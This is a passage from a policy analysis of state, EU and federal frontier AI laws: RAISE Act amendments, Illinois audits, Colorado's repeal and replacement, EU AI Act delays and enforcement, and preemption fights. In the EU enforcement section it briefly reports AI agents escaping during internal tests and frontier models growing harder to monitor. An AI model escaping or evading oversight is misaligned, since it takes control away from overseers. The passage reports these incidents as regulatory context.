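New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model at that bill's cost threshold.

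Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often use this procedure, called a chapter amendment, to change a bill without vetoing it. Legislators introduced the amending bill in the first week of January and completed it on 20 March, and Hochul signed it a week later.

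The amendments to New York's RAISE Act matched its scope to that of California's law, so its main duties now fall on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and removed the ban on releasing risky models. The law firm Fisher Phillips called the agreed version "narrower and less punitive" than the June version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists an outside review of each developer's safety plan among four main requirements, but this did not become a yearly audit duty.

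New York kept some terms that are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, instead of to the attorney general. The office can also write binding rules. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of these provisions a marked departure from California's law.

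The office could use its rulemaking power to tighten or loosen the duties without a new statute. The governor appoints the head of the department, while New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately, so the amendment moved the reports closer to the governor's control. A governor who supports the law may use the office well, but one who opposes it could weaken the office more easily than a duty fixed in the statute.

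The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record of compliance yet.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The bill drew heavily on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But it also requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, a requirement that neither of those laws had kept.

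Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027. The safety framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. It also gives opponents almost eighteen months from signature to repeal the audit requirement before it takes effect.

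California returned to AI audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes this framework as voluntary, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

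Tech trade associations opposed SB 813 anyway, while AI safety groups supported it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Companies could already hire outside testers, so the two laws mainly affect who can claim official approval to do the work. The laws may matter more from 2028, when developers covered by the Illinois law will need auditors and California will have a list of them.

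### Most of the dilution came before signature

| Bill | Months from introduction to signature | Main concessions | Repeal attempt since |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed after about 8 | Repeated amendments, then the whole bill | Does not apply |
| SB 53, California | About 9, or 20 counting from SB 1047 | Duty of care, audits, shutdown, damages and wider whistleblower cover | None apparent |
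| RAISE Act, New York | About 9, or nearly 13 to the amended text | Bar on risky releases and nine-tenths of the maximum penalty | None apparent |
| SB 315, Illinois | No more than about 18 | Framework and audit duties wait until 2028 | None apparent |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | About 19 | Audits remain voluntary | None apparent |

The Illinois figure is an upper limit, because the legislature that passed the bill first met in January 2025. A repeal bill that failed in committee could also have gone unnoticed, but none seems to have come close to passing.

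These laws lost most of their content while governors could still veto them. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 removed its strongest duties, and Wiener did not put them back into SB 53. Hochul agreed to sign New York's act only if it was weakened. The state formally made the changes three months after she signed, and it doesn't seem to have enforced the stronger text in between.

Lobbying is most effective when a bill is awaiting the governor's signature. At that stage a company needs to persuade only one person to veto it, but once the bill is law, the company must also get a repeal through the legislature. Opponents of a strict bill therefore have good reason to concentrate their effort before it is signed, and supporters have good reason to drop some of its duties to get a law enacted.

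Since California's law was signed, changes there have gone the other way. The state has added the two audit laws, and its officials have proposed broader safety standards. Illinois started from the California and New York texts and added a stronger duty. A modest law can therefore give legislators something to extend, although this has happened over only a year so far and under governments that already favoured regulation.

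### Do the laws last because they ask for little?

SB 53 places a fairly light burden on the largest companies it covers. Most of them already published frameworks, they write the terms of those frameworks themselves, and the fines are small. They therefore have little reason to spend money and risk goodwill seeking repeal. OpenAI's request for a stronger law fits this explanation.

Having several similar laws may also help them last. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard. Repealing one law would do little for a developer still subject to the other two. Developers that want relief from all three would do better to seek a federal law that overrides them. Although the state laws impose only light duties, they still face a federal campaign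 against state AI laws.

It is hard to test whether frontier AI laws have lasted because their duties are light, since there is no strict one to compare them with. SB 1047 failed, and New York amended the original, stricter RAISE Act before its start date. Colorado legislators postponed their state's broader AI law before it took effect, which suggests that heavier duties attract more resistance, but that law regulates different uses of AI and a different set of companies.

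Opponents of these laws have not yet had the power to repeal them in any of the three states. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three when the laws passed. California will have a new governor in January 2027 because Newsom can't serve a third term. A governor who disliked SB 53 could not repeal it alone, but could veto bills to strengthen it and appoint an emergency services director who made little use of incident reports. The governor could not stop the separately elected attorney general from seeking penalties.

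The Illinois audit requirement will be a better test than SB 53 of whether these laws survive only because they require little, since it makes large developers pay an outsider to look for failures. If developers accept the audits in 2028 without trying to remove the requirement, that explanation will look much weaker.

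## Laws postponed before they took effect in Colorado and the EU

Governors and companies weakened the state frontier laws mostly before they were signed. In Colorado and the European Union, legislators passed broad AI statutes, then reopened them before the contested duties took effect.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act concerned discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It was not a frontier safety law, since it placed no duties on companies to prevent catastrophes, but it shows how a signed statute can be undone without a court striking it down or a new party taking power. The EU AI Act has comparable rules on sensitive uses of AI and separate rules on general-purpose models, so the two kinds of rules can be compared within one law.

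### A signature with reservations

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's bill, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. The House had passed it 41 to 22, with about six Democrats and most Republicans voting against it, and the Senate had passed it 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

Colorado's law drew partly on the EU AI Act, as Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) points out. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system treats people worse because of a trait such as race, sex or age. Those businesses also had to run risk-management programmes and review each system every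 year.

Polis told legislators that he was signing "with reservations" because he feared the law would hold back a growing industry. He asked companies and others to use the time before the law took effect to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). His request invited industry groups that had wanted a veto to keep lobbying.

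Polis signed the law before securing any changes, unlike New York's governor with the RAISE Act. Colorado's law was not due to take effect until 1 February 2026, which gave its opponents 625 days, including the whole 2025 legislative session.

### Postponement, lawsuits and repeal

Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 session and tried again in a special session that August. By then, Polis was warning about costs to state and local government as well as to businesses. Members filed four bills in a few days, but legislators, civil society groups and a divided business lobby couldn't agree on any of them, according to LexBlog.

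The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) postponed the start of the state's AI law to 30 June 2026, though its title still gave the aim as "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems". Governor Polis signed it on 28 August to give legislators time to work on amendments in 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025).

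The five-month delay changed the bargaining because it moved the law's start date past the end of the 2026 session. Under the old date, the law would have been in force for most of the session, and its opponents would have had to remove duties that companies were already carrying out.

Musk's company xAI then sued to stop the law, and so did the Justice Department, which Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the litigation continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The state's attorney general also said he would not enforce the original law, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. No court had ruled on whether the law was valid when legislators replaced it.

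Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, introduced its replacement four days after the court order. The Senate passed the bill by 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction and 47 days before the old law was due to start. Rodriguez called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

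The lawsuits probably broke the stalemate, because once the court had blocked the 2024 law, its supporters had less to lose by accepting a weaker one. But legislators might well have weakened the law that spring without a lawsuit. The governor had wanted changes for two years, and the start date was close. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation in which technology companies warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado.

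### The duties that disappeared

| Matter | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and by businesses using their systems | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Required of businesses using high-risk systems | Dropped |
| Yearly review for discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination discovered | Within 90 days | Dropped |
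| Information from developers to their customers | Required | Kept in simpler form |
| Notice to the people affected | Required | Kept |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Required | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correcting data and asking for human review | Required, with human review where technically feasible | Kept, with human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

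The biggest loss in Colorado's replacement law is the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) singles out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Under the replacement law, a rejected job applicant can learn that software ranked her, correct her data and ask for a person to review the decision. But she can't tell from her own rejection whether the software turns down older women more often than other applicants. The original law's yearly reviews were meant to find such patterns.

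The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also lets only the attorney general enforce these duties. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company must get 60 days to do so before being taken to court. Older discrimination law still applies, and the new statute sets rules for how courts divide fault between a developer and its customer. People can therefore still sue over a discriminatory decision, but fewer companies will have to look for discrimination beforehand.

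The new act was formally a reversal, since it repealed the old provisions and replaced them. The 2024 duties never took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also objected to the further delay. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) was less critical, noting that the lighter law still applies broadly to AI used in important decisions about people.

The replacement may be more durable than the original act. It passed with far more votes, and no regular legislative session falls between its signing and its start date, so changing it before then would require a special session. The remaining threat in May was xAI's lawsuit, which could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

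### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates.

The high-risk rules apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep documentation, control quality and make human oversight possible. Some organisations that use these systems must also assess how they affect people's rights.

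The rules on general-purpose models apply to the companies that develop the models, regardless of how customers use them. Every provider must document its models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

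| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
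| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Models already on the market when the general-purpose duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the amendment in November 2025. It wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states made those the fixed start dates, which removed the Commission's discretion over timing.

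EU negotiators failed to agree on amending the AI Act in late April 2026 but struck a deal on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The member states gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. It went from proposal to law in about eight months, while the original Act took more than three years.

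Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, besides the delay, the amendment added the ban on sexual imagery and gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The amendment also spared AI in machinery from double regulation under the Act and the EU's machinery rules. The wiki attributes that exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, but a wiki is weak evidence for a claim about motive. National Law Review warned companies against treating the package as a broad pause on AI regulation.

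Supporters presented the amendment as a way to cut the burden on companies and fix acknowledged problems in carrying out the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The best argument for it was that the standards bodies hadn't finished the EU's official technical standards. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, each company would have had to interpret the Act for itself and perhaps redo the work later.

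The Commission was also late. In November 2026 it was still collecting comments on a draft template for the rights assessments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The original timetable would have required organisations to do these assessments starting three months earlier.

Opponents replied that people facing automated decisions about jobs, credit or policing would wait another 16 months for protection. More than 100 civil society groups and unions had attacked the wider package of digital reforms in November 2025 as a rollback of fundamental rights. The delay also exempts more systems, because the Act does not cover most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. Some of them may remain in use, still exempt, for many years.

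The delay also favoured companies that had held off in the hope of a postponement over those that had prepared on time. As a result, more companies may put off preparing for the next deadline.

Some postponement seems justified, since a duty protects few people if nobody knows how to meet it. A 16-month postponement is harder to justify, because the Commission and the standards bodies caused much of the delay. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describing the Act as a "clear, risk-based and durable framework" days after the amendment took effect. That description fits the general-purpose rules better than the high-risk ones. If the next amendment also takes eight months, opponents who want to move the December 2027 date would need a proposal by about April 2027.

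### The code of practice and the companies that declined

The duties for general-purpose AI models are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice describing how to meet them. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

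Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

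Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice matters less than refusing a voluntary pledge would, because Meta has the same legal duties under the AI Act as OpenAI, which signed. Meta has to show by some other means that it meets them, and it may face more questions from the Commission. The code's legal backing also gives signatories less reason to withdraw, since they would still need to satisfy the statute.

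### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

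Brussels gained new powers to enforce the AI Act days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Tech Policy Press reported in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that the Digital SME Alliance, a lobby for small technology firms, had complained that Europe's response was "silence".

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he may have better access to the documents, but either way the Commission acted within four weeks.

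One set of requests to developers covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper training-data summaries or taken part in informal talks. A request doesn't imply a violation, but a company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to the Swiss news report *KI-Angriffe*.

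By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model provider under the Act or ordered one to withdraw a model.

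A formal case could depend on the Act's research exemptions, since the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during that research. Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but no EU court has tested that reading in a case like this. Still, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks gives the Commission more room than California had under SB 53 to argue that the law covers such escapes.

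Several research and advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November asking for full use of these powers. According to Uuk, they also warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The duties would still depend on those declarations even if the Commission won its first case.

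### Why the model rules kept their dates

Industry pressure alone can't explain why the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose ones. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause on both. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause, and the general-purpose duties began on time a month later. That November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

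By then the general-purpose duties had been in force for more than three months, and most of the leading developers had signed the code. Postponing the duties would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following. This probably helped protect them in 2026, but it can't explain why they weren't postponed when a delay was requested in July 2025, before they had taken effect.

The number of regulated organisations seems more important. The Commission's requests went to a few dozen model developers. The high-risk rules affect employers, banks, schools, police forces and manufacturers across 27 countries, all represented by governments or trade associations. Colorado's law had a similarly wide reach, and the state itself stood to bear some of the costs. European governments also had fewer domestic companies to protect from the general-purpose rules, since most leading developers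 outside China are American. But those rules create a different political problem, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies.

Supporting documents were late for both the EU's general-purpose AI rules and its high-risk rules. Experts finished the code of practice for general-purpose AI before those duties began, but the standards bodies didn't finish the high-risk standards in time. The missing standards gave the Commission a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, and may have made postponement necessary. Colorado's broad law didn't depend on unfinished technical standards, but legislators still replaced it.

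The EU also imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models a year before the Commission could fine them for violations. Mätzler describes the Commission's supervision during that year as very cooperative. Companies had less reason to fight a rule that carried no fines at first, and by the time fines became possible they had already organised themselves to comply.

The Commission made its proposal five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so fear of frontier models doesn't explain the original choice. Mythos and the summer's escapes may have discouraged anyone from reopening the general-purpose rules later.

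The small number of companies and the finished code look like the strongest explanations. But the two sets of EU duties differed in almost every relevant way, and Colorado adds only one more case, so the evidence can't show how much each factor mattered.

### The weakness of long lead-in periods

Colorado's law had a planned lead-in of 625 days, and the EU's stand-alone high-risk rules had 731. Legislators postponed both. The EU's general-purpose AI duties, with 366 days, and California's SB 53, with 94, both started on time. The longer lead-ins probably aren't the only cause of the delays, because drafters tend to allow more time for heavier duties that affect more organisations, and those duties would meet more resistance on any timetable.

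Still, a long gap between a law's passage and its effective date gives opponents advantages. The law's costs are only forecasts, so companies can exaggerate them and regulators have no data to contradict them. Nobody has yet used the law to overturn a wrong decision, so supporters have no beneficiaries to bring to a hearing. Opponents also have time to sue, wait for a friendlier legislature, or ask for a short postponement that leads to a longer one.

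Organisations need time to prepare, and there would be better reasons to repeal a law that took effect before anyone could comply. Legislators can reduce the risk that a law is changed before it takes effect by starting simple duties early and adding penalties later, as the EU did with general-purpose models, or by setting a start date before the next legislative session, as Colorado did in its replacement law.

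Illinois's audit requirement is the riskier approach, but it applies to only a few large companies, which may be enough to protect it.

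## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. By early December 2026 they had not produced a federal statute or court ruling that displaced one, but they had helped to stop a bill in Utah and to weaken Colorado's law, which the state's own legislators rewrote.

### How a state law falls without the state's consent

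Federal law can override, or preempt, state law because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Even if Congress hasn't explicitly preempted a state law, a court may find it preempted when a company can't obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left the states no room to regulate it.

A New York climate law sought $75 billion from energy producers for production between 2000 and 2024. In 2026 a federal court struck it down, holding that the Clean Air Act was the exclusive framework for regulating air pollution that crosses state lines, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Congress has passed no comparably long and detailed statute on frontier AI against which a court could compare a state's law.

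Federal agencies can preempt state law too, but only within powers that Congress has given them. An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. Federal officials can still sue a state for violating the Constitution, or threaten to withhold federal money.

### Two failures in Congress in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but requires provisions to concern the budget. Senate Republicans therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants.

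Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium, then abandoned it and forced a vote on removal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters who saw they had lost also voted for removal. Still, the House had already passed a version, in a bill that needed no Democratic votes. That version would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the Senate vote.

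By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after the defence bill text came out. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. It also made states with such laws ineligible for any money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme left over after they had paid to build their networks.

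A state that ignores the order breaks no law. States could also challenge the broadband threat on the grounds that defeated Trump's 2017 order against sanctuary cities. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). More than three months later, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The Commerce Department still seemed not to have published its list by then, judging by Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). No state appears to have lost broadband money because of its AI laws.

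The Justice Department's case against Colorado relied at least partly on the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. Colorado's law exempted AI systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argued that this exemption let companies treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution demands. That argument would be hard to use against the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The department doesn't appear to have sued over any of them.

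Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction. Legislators then replaced the law, so the lawsuit helped to change Colorado's policy without a court ruling on the government's argument.

A judge did rule on a different state AI law in September, refusing xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The judge refused partly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law to sue, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. xAI has appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* classifies the suit as a private challenge based on free speech, so the ruling offers little guidance on preemption.

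The order has mostly failed to deter states from regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month Trump signed the order. In May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, and National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reported that the pace increased further between May and August.

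### The White House framework and the FTC proposal

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal AI law it wanted Congress to pass. It proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not penalise developers when somebody else uses their product to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their say over where companies build data centres, and their rules on their own use of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*.

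The framework has no legal force. Its main effect may have been on negotiations in the House, since the draft bill that followed in June made a similar distinction between building AI and using it.

Trump's December order had also asked the FTC for a statement on preemption. The theory is that a state law requiring a company to alter an AI system's truthful output forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft. Under the draft, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, a law like the one Colorado had replaced seven weeks earlier is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

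Like other guidance, a policy statement doesn't bind the courts, and this one was still a proposal in late November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the commission it has no authority to preempt state law. Even if a court accepted the preemption theory, it would have little effect on the frontier laws, because publishing a safety plan doesn't require a company to change what its model tells users.

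| Attempt | Legal force | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | A statute, if passed | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Clause for the 2025 defence bill | A statute, if passed | Negotiators left it out |
| Executive Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies only | Justice Department joined one suit against Colorado, with no ruling on the law's validity |
| White House framework | None | No statute |
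| FTC policy statement | None while a proposal, and little afterwards | Still a proposal |

### How a letter helped to stop Utah's bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives and a former Google employee, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. The bill, which resembled California's SB 53, would have imposed duties on developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Companies with popular chatbots would also have needed a plan for protecting children.

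A state House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia has since said he withdrew it.

The letter had no legal force, but Republicans run Utah, and their Senate leaders had reasons to avoid a fight with a president of their own party. Democratic governors in New York, Illinois and Connecticut did not have those reasons. The letter's timing and recipient make it a likely cause of the bill's failure, though state bills often fail and there may have been other causes.

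White House pressure seems to work best on unpassed bills in Republican states, which affects where frontier laws can spread. Laws in those states would show that support for such rules crosses party lines. The effect of the pressure may not last, since Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

### The Great American AI Act draft

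On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would create national safety duties in exchange for a three-year limit on state laws.

The draft's duties went further than California's. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents, within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have had to hire a private verifier licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The verifier would have checked whether the company kept to its framework and whether the framework was good enough, which California's law leaves to the company. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. The draft would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year, according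 to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They would have kept laws on how people use AI, general laws such as civil rights laws, and ordinary lawsuits over defective products. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" and a California law on training data as preempted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself made no such distinction, and all four laws would have lost their force.

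Trahan's office defended the sunset clause as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the federal framework and audit duties would also have expired after three years. Companies that disliked them would only have had to block a renewal.

Safety and consumer groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state measures in court. Their fear is reasonable, because a company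 could argue that obeying almost any state AI rule means changing how it develops its models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with two more members from each party. It dropped the workforce and research chapters and changed the terms offered to the states.

| Matter | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
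| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who must have a licensed verifier judge its safeguards | The same companies | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Emergency power to restrict a model | None in the sponsors' summary | Commerce secretary, for 90 days at a time |
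| State laws displaced | Laws specifically on developing AI models | New duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| End of the limit on states | After three years | No end date |

The bill's spending test covers well-funded laboratories that sell little, which avoid the heaviest duties under California's law. Most fines under the bill could reach $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the state treated it as a single violation.

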